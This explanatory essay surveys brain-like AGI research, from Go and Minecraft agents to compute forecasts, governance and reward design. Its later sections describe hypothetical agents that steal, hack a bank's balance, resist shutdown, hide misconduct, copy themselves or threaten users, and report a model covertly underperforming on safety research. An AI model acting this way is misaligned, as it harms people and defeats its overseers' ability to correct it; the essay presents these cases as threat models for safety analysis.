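The best-known comparison between starting with human knowledge and starting without it comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began with random moves. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), after 36 hours it overtook the version that had played Lee, which had trained for several months. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports that the new program played 4.9 million practice games in three days. AlphaGo Zero won a match between the two programs 100–0, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025).

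AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the match does not isolate the effect of human games. In a cleaner test, reported in their 2017 paper on the program, David Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It started out stronger than the self-taught network and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but within 24 hours the self-taught network was beating it.

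AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than top professionals when it played without looking ahead, and search added more than 2,000 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) gives ratings without search of about 2,200 for AlphaGo's network and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's, compared with 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after 40 days of training.

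Programs that learned without human games still discovered some of what human players know. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that human players study, and found new ones. Its successor, AlphaZero, rediscovered common human chess openings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports 100-game matches in which AlphaZero lost no games to the leading chess program Stockfish and eight to Elmo, a leading program for the Japanese game shogi.

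Board games are unusually well suited to learning from nothing because the rules are a perfect world model, practice takes only computing time, and the result is clear. A machine that has to learn how companies or laboratories work cannot practice on 4.9 million of them in three days.

### Learning from video and from language models

Minecraft is closer to the real world in this respect, because a player has to work out from the screen how things behave. To get a diamond, the player must gather wood, make tools, and use them to mine the materials for better ones. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

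*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained to mine diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. It first learned to predict the next moments of video from the player's actions, then learned to imitate the contractors, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% and got a diamond in 0.7%.

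The researchers also trained imitators on the contractors' recordings from different starting points. An imitator that started from Gemma 3, a general model pretrained on images and text, clearly beat one that started with no pretraining, and made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An imitator that started from Dreamer 4's world model, which had already learned to predict the game itself, did better still.

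Earlier agents give a rougher comparison:

| Agent | Human recordings of the game | Its own practice in the game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Found diamonds in every training run |
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours, plus 270,000 hours of web video | None | Made sticks in 53% of games |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same | 194,000 hours | Obtained diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
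| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, with no human data. Starting without human knowledge looks surprisingly good on these figures, but DreamerV3 had an easier task than the other agents. It received a list of what it was carrying and could craft an item with a single command, while the others had to use the menus with a mouse.

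Web video rarely comes with a record of which keys the player pressed, so it matters how many such records a world model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained a world model that learned mostly from watching video. They gave it all the video but the actions for only 100 hours of it, and it gained 85% or 100% of the accuracy that a full set of actions would have added, depending on the measure. With actions for only 10 hours, it gained 53% or 75%.

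The rewards came from the recordings too. The contractors' data included a log of events such as obtaining an item, and the agent learned to recognise these events in its own world model. This solved the grounding problem for obtaining an iron pickaxe, but no similar log exists for moments of kindness.

Robots can borrow from video as well. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a model of the type LeCun favours, and he is one of the authors. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To make the arm do something, the researchers show it a photograph of the desired result. The system then searches for the sequence of actions a that makes

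‖P(a) − z‖

as small as possible, where P(a) is the model's prediction of how the scene will end up and z is its internal description of the photograph. It carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the search.

In two laboratories that the model had never seen, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%, although it had learned from over a million robot recordings. The team ran only ten trials per object in each laboratory and chose the camera position by hand after trying several. The arm also needed three photographs for each of these tasks, two of them showing intermediate stages. The photographs took the place of a reward function. This avoids the grounding problem when the goal is a cup on a table, but a photograph can't specify an abstract goal such as a fair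 decision.

In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind started from a language model instead. They tested two versions of Google's Gemini on tasks in ten virtual worlds. Both had a vast store of facts about games, but without further training the smaller version completed only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger one 7.0%. After training on recorded human play and then by reinforcement learning, the smaller version came close to the human success rate.

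SIMA 2's borrowed knowledge mattered more in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft it succeeded in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1, which had no language model at its core, succeeded in two. SIMA 2 also had extra training of other kinds, so not all of the difference comes from Gemini. Training also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test, relative to the original Gemini model.

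The team also used Gemini to set tasks, such as "gather the berries", and to score videos of the agent's attempts out of 100. The agent trained on its own scored attempts in a Viking survival game that was new to it. After several rounds, its scores passed 50, the threshold for success, across a fixed set of tasks. The team calls Gemini, in this role, a universal reward function. It goes further towards solving the grounding problem than an event log or a photograph, because developers can reward anything they can describe in words and Gemini can detect. Honesty is hard to reward this way because it is hard for Gemini to detect.

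### Whether a brain-like learner would imitate

DeepMind first built a version of AlphaGo that learned from human games, and it beat Lee Sedol before AlphaGo Zero existed. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects something similar to happen with any new kind of AI.

Byrnes disagrees, and he illustrates why with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. If Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she says "huh?". A language model trained on Bob's remark becomes more likely to produce it in a similar context, whether or not it makes sense of it. Byrnes thinks a reflex for repeating Bob would make Alice a worse learner. Being able to predict what Bob would say does help her, but he considers that different from imitation. He also expects imitation to take a model no further than about the level of existing human knowledge.

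Greenblatt replied in the comments on Byrnes's essay that nearly every approach to AI allows developers to mix imitation with reinforcement learning. Developers can modify a brain-like algorithm, so how brains work doesn't determine whether they can add imitation. He thinks human brains would probably perform better with some changes and an enormous amount of imitation of the best human data. He argues that an early version of a brain-like method would be inefficient, and that developers would add imitation to make it useful sooner, which would also make progress through the human range more gradual. He also thinks the distinction between imitation and prediction isn't very important, as long as data from humans helps.

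Byrnes answered that he expected a system that included imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse. His claims concern what happens once a new method can do things that language models can't.

The experiments favour Greenblatt on what developers would do. Dreamer 4 began by imitating the contractors and then improved on them through practice, with the largest gains on the hardest items. AlphaGo also surpassed the human players it imitated, so starting with imitation does not limit how good a system can become if it goes on to learn in other ways. But Silver's test with two networks of the same design fits Byrnes's view of the long run, since the human games gave an advantage that lasted less than a day. Imitation can still be worth adding for its early advantage, even if it contributes nothing in the end, because early progress would matter to a team with an unfinished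 machine and impatient investors.

Another reader of the essay challenged both of them, arguing that a machine that learns by studying what people know, without copying them, will also have less to learn once it has caught up with them. Byrnes's machine might therefore slow down at around the human level too.

A machine might pick up human habits of conduct by imitation, but whether it kept them would depend on its later training. Hafner and colleagues penalised Dreamer 4 for straying too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Developers of a brain-like machine could do the same, but they would be tempted to weaken the penalty whenever it held back performance.

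### What a learner driver brings to the car

Byrnes's comparison of a learner driver with the self-driving industry does not show how much of the human advantage comes from earlier experience and from roads built for people. One reader of *We need a field of Reward Function Design* estimated that driving had taken billions of person-years and tens of millions of deaths to reach its present state. Early motorists were experienced adults, yet they often did things that would now force a self-driving team to redesign its system.

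*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (June 2026) argued more broadly that most comparisons of this type are unfair. People appear to have far higher sample efficiency, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of data. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments, at least 100,000 times as much. The essay attributes the difference mainly to people's prior knowledge, the size of their brains, and learning methods that engineers already understand but have not yet applied to language models.

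A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues supports the point about prior knowledge. They changed the graphics of a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys were no longer recognisable. With the main visual cues hidden, people took more than 20 minutes to finish instead of under two, and many resorted to memorising moves. Hiding most of those cues hardly affected a machine learner on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of such objects to apply.

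Byrnes responded that the critics had missed his point. He argued that no known general learning algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person from 30 hours of practice in a real car, even if it had first spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching YouTube and reading. If one could, he said, companies would have used it, since it would have been much easier than what they did. This version of the example is harder to dismiss because it gives the machine something like a person's childhood experience, though it leaves out whatever evolution built in.

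The essay's author answered that such a machine might be too big for a car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough to store roughly 32 billion network parameters, while the brain has some 150 trillion synapses. The author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm, EfficientZero V2, could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving experience, which is far less than Waymo's 200 million miles but far more than 30 hours. The author conceded that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to learn a world model that carries over to new situations.

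EfficientZero V2 already learns some Atari games very fast, beating the human benchmark on 15 of 26 after two hours of play per game. It could fail badly on the others, scoring 100 on *Private Eye*, compared with about 70,000 for humans. That game rarely gives points and requires systematic exploration, so knowing what the pictures mean helps greatly. Byrnes also questioned how to count the practice, since the algorithm replays its experience many times and simulates continuations. He wrote that if AlphaZero had played only 100 of its 40 million games in the real environment and simulated the rest, the 40 million would still matter.

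Network size explains some of the gap. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached superhuman scores on the same two-hour Atari test partly by using larger networks. For language models, the essay relies on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and that others later corrected:

L = E + A/N^0.35 + B/D^0.37

Here L is the model's prediction error, N the size of the network, D the amount of training text, and E the error that remains however large N and D become. A larger network can reach the same L with less text, but the last term depends only on D, which limits the saving. For a model whose size and training data make the best use of a given amount of computation, the formula implies that even an infinitely large network would need about a seventh as much text. This saving is useful but far smaller than a factor of 100,000. Networks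 that are small for the amount of data they train on, such as those in cars, would gain more from extra size.

The rest of the explanation must then come from nonverbal experience, innate structure or a better algorithm. The essay estimates that by the age of twelve a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. Byrnes pointed out that people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. If people learned quickly because of visual data, both groups should be at a serious disadvantage.

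Neither side thinks current machines learn everything as efficiently as people do. The essay's author expects that engineers can mostly close the gap by combining known methods, and that doing so will usually take more computing power per piece of data. Byrnes expects an undiscovered algorithm that needs less data and less computing power.

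## Estimates of how soon brain-like AGI could arrive

Nobody can say when researchers will discover such an algorithm, but a forecast can at least separate the things it depends on. A brain-like AGI needs a learning method like the cortex's, knowledge in a form it can use, and the drives needed for competence. It can't arrive before the last of these is ready:

arrival = latest of (learning method, knowledge, drives needed for competence)

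The formula leaves out social drives because, on Byrnes's account, the machine would work without them. If it arrives before anyone can write these drives, people would have to live with a capable machine that nobody knows how to make kind. This dangerous period would last until someone learned to write them.

The dates below are fictional and only show how the formula behaves.

| Invented dates | Few drives needed | Many drives needed |
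|---|---|---|
| Knowledge ready | 2026 | 2026 |
| Learning method found | 2036 | 2036 |
| Drives needed for competence written | 2037 | 2047 |
| **Arrival** | 2037 | 2047 |
| Social drives written | 2050 | 2050 |
| **Dangerous interval** | 13 years | 3 years |

In both columns, the knowledge to be borrowed already exists, so improving it would not make the AGI arrive any sooner. Borrowing it avoids what might have been a very long wait, and the arrival date then depends on the learning method and the drives.

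If a few simple drives are enough, brain-like AGI arrives 13 years before anyone can make it care about people. If Marblestone is right that the brain needs many well-timed training signals, AGI arrives a decade later and the gap shrinks to three years. The gap might even close, because researchers who spent that decade working out how the hypothalamus and brainstem train the cortex would probably also learn a good deal about social drives, and they would only need to make AGI care about people three years sooner.

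The dates are not really independent. The drives come after the learning method in both columns because nobody can test a set of drives without a learner to train. The interval could also continue past its official end, since people might know how to write social drives and still not use them.

### One childhood or all of evolution

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead estimates when developers could afford the computation needed for "transformative AI" (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the brain as evidence of how many arithmetic operations intelligence requires. Two of her benchmarks are directly relevant to the scenario.

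One counts the operations in a single human brain between birth and the age of about 32. Cotra put the brain's speed at 10^15 operations per second, which gives

10^15 per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

The other counts everything that happened in the brains of all animals since the first neurons evolved. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra took a nematode worm as the average ancestor, with 10,000 operations per second, and assumed that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 operations per second, and evolution took roughly 10^16 seconds:

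10^25 per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 operations

That is a hundred million billion times as much as one childhood and early adulthood.

Cotra didn't think researchers could match a human lifetime exactly, so she raised the typical requirement about a thousandfold. This was partly because the programs of the time needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She also thought that babies might be born with expectations about faces, language and objects, which researchers would need trial and error to reproduce. Even after this adjustment, she gave the lifetime estimate only 5% of the weight and the evolution estimate 10%, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Most of the rest went to estimates for a brain-sized neural network trained with the methods of 2020. Her median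 date was about 2050.

Her main objection was that if a lifetime's worth of computation were enough, rich companies could already have afforded it and would have built the machine. This is a good argument about any method known in 2020. It has much less force against Byrnes, because even a rich company can't train an algorithm that nobody has written.

The argument for the lifetime yardstick is that evolution's total includes the computation used to find the learning method and the drives, whereas engineers who copy the finished versions only need to run them. If they can copy the learning method but not the drives, they will have to repeat part of the search, though probably a small part. Trying a thousand different reward functions, each for a full lifetime of training, would take 10^27 operations, which matches Cotra's thousandfold adjustment. A million lifetimes would take 10^30, about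 50,000 times as much as training GPT-4 but still 100 billion times less than evolution. Most bad reward functions would also fail early, so engineers could cut those runs short.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the dangers of superintelligence, thought the right figure lay between the estimates based on evolution and childhood. According to *Bio Anchors*, he saw evolution as blind chance that eventually finds good things, and a child as an intelligent learner trying to get the most out of its data. He expected new methods to make AI arrive sooner.

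Cotra's median estimate now looks too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander attributes the error mainly to her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more productive each year, but the true figure was closer to 200%. He also finds that progress has been fairly smooth, without the paradigm change that Yudkowsky expected to invalidate her calculation. The faster progress came from the data-hungry methods that Byrnes thinks will fall short, not from discovering the brain's method.

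### Whether a childhood fits on a gaming computer

If Byrnes is right, affordable hardware for brain-like AGI has existed for years, and researchers lack only the algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that such an AGI could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computation that companies were using to train language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, which took 2×10^25 operations, so his guess comes to 2×10^22.

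His own estimates for the brain allow a check. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he starts from about 10^14 synapses, each of which passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. He counts one operation per signal and treats 10^14 operations per second as a very conservative upper limit. Twenty years is about 6.3×10^8 seconds, so a childhood comes to

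10^14 × 6.3×10^8 = 6.3×10^22 operations

This is three times his guess for the machine, which is close for this sort of estimate. With Cotra's higher estimate of the brain's speed, the total would be about 30 times his guess.

But Byrnes also thinks that good code could do the brain's work with perhaps 100 times fewer operations than a simulation of its neurons. He notes that a laptop multiplies two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. With that reduction, a childhood would need only 6.3×10^20 operations. His guess for the machine therefore falls comfortably within his range, but the range is wide, and he admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

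Byrnes's suggestion that training might take many months on a single gaming graphics card depends heavily on that factor. The card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8.3×10^13 operations per second, so 2×10^22 operations would take seven and a half years. With the full hundredfold saving, a childhood would take about three months. A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that such cards reach their top speeds only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. Someone would therefore have to rewrite the brain's method to suit the chip.

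Memory might be a tighter limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, which would fit on the card. Another reader then reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, and Byrnes raised his estimate to 100 gigabytes, which would not fit. Jacob Cannell, who has written his own forecasts based on brain computation, thinks training would need about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory.

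Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that anyone can rent. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so ten would perform 2×10^22 operations in just over three weeks at full speed. Even if he has underestimated the computation a thousandfold, the machine would cost no more to train than GPT-4 did, so the scenario does not depend on a gaming computer being enough.

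### Five to twenty-five years

Byrnes estimates the date by adding up the work that remains. In *Two subsystems*, he says researchers could plausibly reverse-engineer the learning method within a decade or two, though it could take longer. He is unsure how long the next step, the drives needed for competence, would take. Writing fast code, fixing faults and running the training would probably add only a couple of years. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but says it could arrive earlier or later than that.

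He gave the same range in June 2025, which puts the arrival of brain-like AGI at roughly 2030 to 2050. He supports the early end by noting that only five years separated the first large language models from GPT-4, and that developers spent part of that time building huge data centres and training a workforce. He doubts it will arrive sooner, based on his own sense of where the research stands. He doesn't say how likely the dates within the range are, so the estimate is mostly a reason not to be confident that AGI will come early or late.

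One reader saw no compelling reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years if language models stalled, since neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's method for a long time. Another put the chance of AGI in the next decade at about 20% even if language models stalled. This second reader estimated that a training run with roughly a human lifetime's computation cost only about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 by 2030. Researchers who can afford many such runs can keep experimenting after many failures.

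Byrnes is more definite about how much research it will take to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. He expects it to take at most 30 person-years, and possibly almost none. Fifteen people could do that much research in two years, which is his upper limit for the calendar time. By contrast, he reads *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, as requiring millions of person-years to make the same progress with language models.

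This difference arises because Byrnes expects most of the work to come before anyone is impressed. A brain-like learner won't attract attention by producing what language models already produce. It has to work things out for itself, and Byrnes can't think of any obstacle to superintelligence that wouldn't also prevent this. He compares it to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring up to the level of a skilled human and very little to take beyond it. Researchers may never release an early version, because improving it would be a better use of their time than selling it.

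If he is right, a system of interest only to researchers could become superintelligent even in a short dangerous interval. Developers could slow down, but he thinks this would require one group to have a long lead and keep its algorithm secret, and would gain months at most. Starting research on social drives after brain-like AGI arrived would therefore be too late.

### Governing something that needs little hardware

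Training advanced AI takes enormous data centres, which are easy to find and belong to a few companies, and many proposals for controlling it rely on this. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training Byrnes's machine would take 500 times fewer operations than that threshold.

He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a machine once the method was public. Telling governments where the big data centres are and what code they run would then help only slightly. The decisive work would happen earlier, when researchers tested small models and published the results, and he considers regulating that research too unlikely to be worth discussing.

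Restricting finished systems would be difficult too. Training today's language models takes far more computation than using them. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, has suggested a ratio of several hundred million, although the figure depends on the unit of use. Byrnes points out that raising a 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as having that engineer work for a year. If brain-like machines resemble people in this way, almost anyone who can run one can train one. He adds that a higher ratio might not help much, because someone would sooner or later leak a trained machine, and adjusting it would take little computation.

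Campaigns to pause AI could backfire. Byrnes complains that they focus on language models, and that researchers trying to replace those models can present themselves as allies. Many of these researchers already describe their work with words such as "controllability" and "robustness". Byrnes thinks the researchers are sincere but mistaken.

These conclusions depend on the first capable version being small. If it needs a large cluster, its makers will have to raise money and rent chips, which regulators could notice. The efficient version might follow a year or more later, and the rules could remain effective until then.

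### Greenblatt's case for a slower climb

Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment on Byrnes's essay that someone will develop a worse brain-like method, and run it on far more hardware, before anyone has a complete and efficient one. He expects a system on a much larger cluster to be automating big parts of AI research more than a year before it is possible to train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

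He doesn't accept that a simple core means quick progress. He says someone could explain the core of modern language models in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years of research to reach their current state. The brain also looks much more complicated to him. AlphaZero passed through the human range in hours, but earlier chess and Go programs took many years to do so.

Greenblatt also estimated how much extra computation AlphaZero's climb required. He measured skill in standard deviations, a unit of how widely human players differ. A skilled player might be 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, a difference of 5.5. From AlphaZero's results he judged that ten times as much computation buys an improvement of 2 to 4. On that basis he put the cost of the whole climb at 30 to 300 times the starting amount. For future AI, he expects only about 1.2 for each tenfold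 increase once systems match the best humans. If that rate applied throughout, the climb would take

10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 40,000 times

as much computation.

How long this takes depends on how much computation the first human-level machine needs. If it needed Byrnes's 2×10^22 operations, 300 times as much would still be less than GPT-4 used, and a large company could buy it at once. Even 40,000 times as much would be only 40 times what GPT-4 used. But if the first version is 1,000 times less efficient than a brain, the sort of inefficiency Greenblatt has in mind, developers could soon run short of chips and have to wait for better algorithms or new factories. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree mainly about how inefficient the method will be when it first becomes useful.

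Byrnes had anticipated much of this. He argued that anyone who predicts slow progress should name the bottleneck. It would have to allow a system to do impressive work but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't see what that would be, particularly since engineers who got stuck could look for hints in some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

Greenblatt pointed to the efficiency of the algorithm. Another reader suggested that the brain might depend on about 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, and a machine with only a few of them might be useful too. A third reader replied that engineers don't have to discover things in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the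 last piece is in place.

Byrnes accepts that there may be many components, but he thinks a machine without an important one would do nothing that language models couldn't, so it would not yet count as impressive. This answer is consistent, but it makes his prediction easier to satisfy as language models improve, because a new method has to do more before anyone notices it and has less left to do afterwards. By late 2026, a brain-like system would have to beat language models that prove famous theorems, which leaves a much smaller gap to superintelligence than there was in June 2025.

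He also compared language models to the Go programs that existed before AlphaGo, which played respectably until a new method overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that if the comparison holds, language models will automate a large share of human work before the new method appears, so it will emerge into a world quite different from today's.

### Language models as researchers

In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools comparable to search engines, and doubted that they would ever become autonomous researchers. Later results have counted strongly against this prediction, especially in mathematics. He had used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a problem can resist enormous effort even if its solution is simple, and AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026.

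A new algorithm is a closer parallel to what Byrnes is waiting for. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported a method by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method this fast that didn't rely on randomness. The researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", which goes beyond what a search engine does, and that they had checked and simplified the result.

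Results in everyday AI research are more mixed. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, shortened its forecasts mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

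AI agents could speed up the search for the brain's learning method. Neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories about the cortex, and few people have time to turn each one into working code and test it. Agents could do much of this cheaply. There is a fairly clear test of success, which is whether the program learns quickly from little experience, although the problem can't be stated as exactly as a theorem.

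AI agents may not find the cortex's learning method soon. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, which would make it harder for them to discover a new kind of learning. Companies may also prefer to use their agents to improve language models, and if the AI Futures Project is right, those models could reach superintelligence before anyone needs the cortex's method.

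If AI speeds up research, the dangerous interval could shrink or grow, depending on which research it speeds up. In the invented example with few drives, arrival is 11 years away in 2026 and social drives are 24 years away, so the interval is 13 years. If AI doubles the speed of all the research, those waits become 5.5 and 12 years, and the interval shrinks to 6.5 years. If it doubles the speed of only the work that leads to arrival, the interval grows to 18.5 years. To keep the interval at 13 years in that case, research on social drives would have to go at about 1.3 times its original speed.

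AI may not meet even that modest requirement. Programmers can test a learning method on a computer in an afternoon, whereas many questions about social drives need experiments on living brains, which can't be rushed. A failed learning method is also easy to spot, but a plausible, mistaken account of compassion might survive for years, since Byrnes notes that people are often impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. However, AI can read the scattered literature on the hypothalamus and suggest which experiments to do first.

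AI may also put less effort into such work. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% when the same sort of work was presented as capabilities research. OpenAI linked the gap to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. Research on compassion might not raise such doubts, and an earlier model showed almost no gap.

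A brain-like AGI's help with research on its own motives would probably come too late. Byrnes argues that by the time it could contribute, turning it into a superintelligence would take only a little more experimenting, while the research on motives would still need new concepts. Language models can help before then, and he favours using them.

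## Arguments about why the drives would be crude and what they would produce

Until research on social drives succeeds, anyone who has the learning method will have to reward something else. Byrnes predicts that they will start with something like a rising bank balance and leave compassion for later. His prediction relies only on ordinary professional incentives. Rewarding the balance takes one line of code and improves the results from the start, while rewarding compassion might take years of neuroscience and, if Byrnes is right that intelligence doesn't need compassion, wouldn't improve those results. In *Two subsystems*, he warns that by the time researchers turn to compassion they may have little time left, and that the relevant brain circuits may be too messy to copy.

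One objection is that companies also have reasons to want well-behaved machines, since customers won't pay for an agent that robs them. A reader of one of Byrnes's essays suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking (obtaining high reward in a way the designer did not intend) before they could reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes answered that developers can train away flagrant lying and cheating because they can see it. He worries about misconduct that only a more capable machine would attempt and would know how to hide. His argument doesn't assume that developers are indifferent to safety, because commercial pressure mostly corrects the faults that somebody notices.

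### From profit to theft

Suppose a machine runs an online shop, and its daily reward is the change in the shop's bank balance. At first it can do little more than adjust prices and answer emails, so honest trade is the best strategy it can find. Then it discovers that taking out a loan raises the balance immediately, and the programmers change the reward to subtract debts. The machine stops paying suppliers, and the programmers subtract unpaid bills too.

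*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) describes "the usual agent debugging loop", in which developers train the agent, watch what it does, switch it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes thinks the loop works well today and will keep producing impressive demonstrations and large profits for quite a while.

A more capable machine could break into the bank's computers and change the balance directly, which its reward function would score as an excellent day. The programmers would want to switch it off, and a machine with a good world model could predict that. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 every month and counts each month's reward as worth 99% of the previous month's. If it runs forever, the total is

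1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

If the programmers switch the machine off after a year, its total reward is about 11.4. A plan that stops them is therefore worth up to 88.6 more, although nobody wrote a reward for survival. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence: very different goals give a machine the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

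Byrnes compares planning around a shutdown to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. The machine could hide the theft, copy itself to other computers and behave normally until nobody could stop it. Less capable machines might try this earlier and fail, which would give some warning. But he expects developers to run the debugging loop until the symptoms disappear and then consider it a success.

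Shortening the machine's horizon would remove most of its motive to prevent a shutdown, because a machine that cared only about the next hour's reward would gain almost nothing by preventing a shutdown next week. Some of David Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind have studied one such method, MONA. Byrnes thinks it is too limiting, because a machine that can't plan more than an hour ahead can't build a company.

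### Rewards from the real world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Rich Sutton present the best-known plan for agents of this type. They argue that human judges hold AI back, because a judge who rates an idea before anyone tries it will mark down good ideas that people don't yet appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens in the world. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. Their possible signals include exam results, profit, likes, energy consumption and power. They also cite an argument that a single signal, pursued effectively enough, could produce broad intelligence.

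However, Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to turn each user's request into a suitable combination of measurements, rather than relying on one crude signal. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the combination to increase their satisfaction. Silver and Sutton suggest that if such a machine began to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

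Byrnes replies that the machine could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, force the user to exercise, or bribe the Spanish examiner. He adds that adjusting the combination wouldn't help if every available combination rewarded something dangerous, and that the machine could get favourable feedback by threatening the user. Byrnes admits that he had to guess how parts of the system would work. Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research.

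Silver and Sutton's scheme is clearly better than a fixed reward for profit, as long as users can recognise what is going wrong and the machine can't stop them from correcting it. Those conditions hold for weak machines but are doubtful for the ones Byrnes worries about. Silver and Sutton also expect real-world experiments to slow AI's self-improvement, because experiments such as drug trials take time. This would slow progress in medicine considerably, but it would do much less to slow a machine breaking into a bank's computers.

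### LeCun's list of drives

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a partial counterexample to the claim that designers ignore social drives. His design has an "intrinsic cost" module, a reward function with the sign reversed, which measures the machine's discomfort. The machine tries to keep this discomfort low over the long run. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the module is hard-wired and that a separate, trainable critic predicts future discomfort. LeCun suggests hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity as possible drives. He also suggests social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant.

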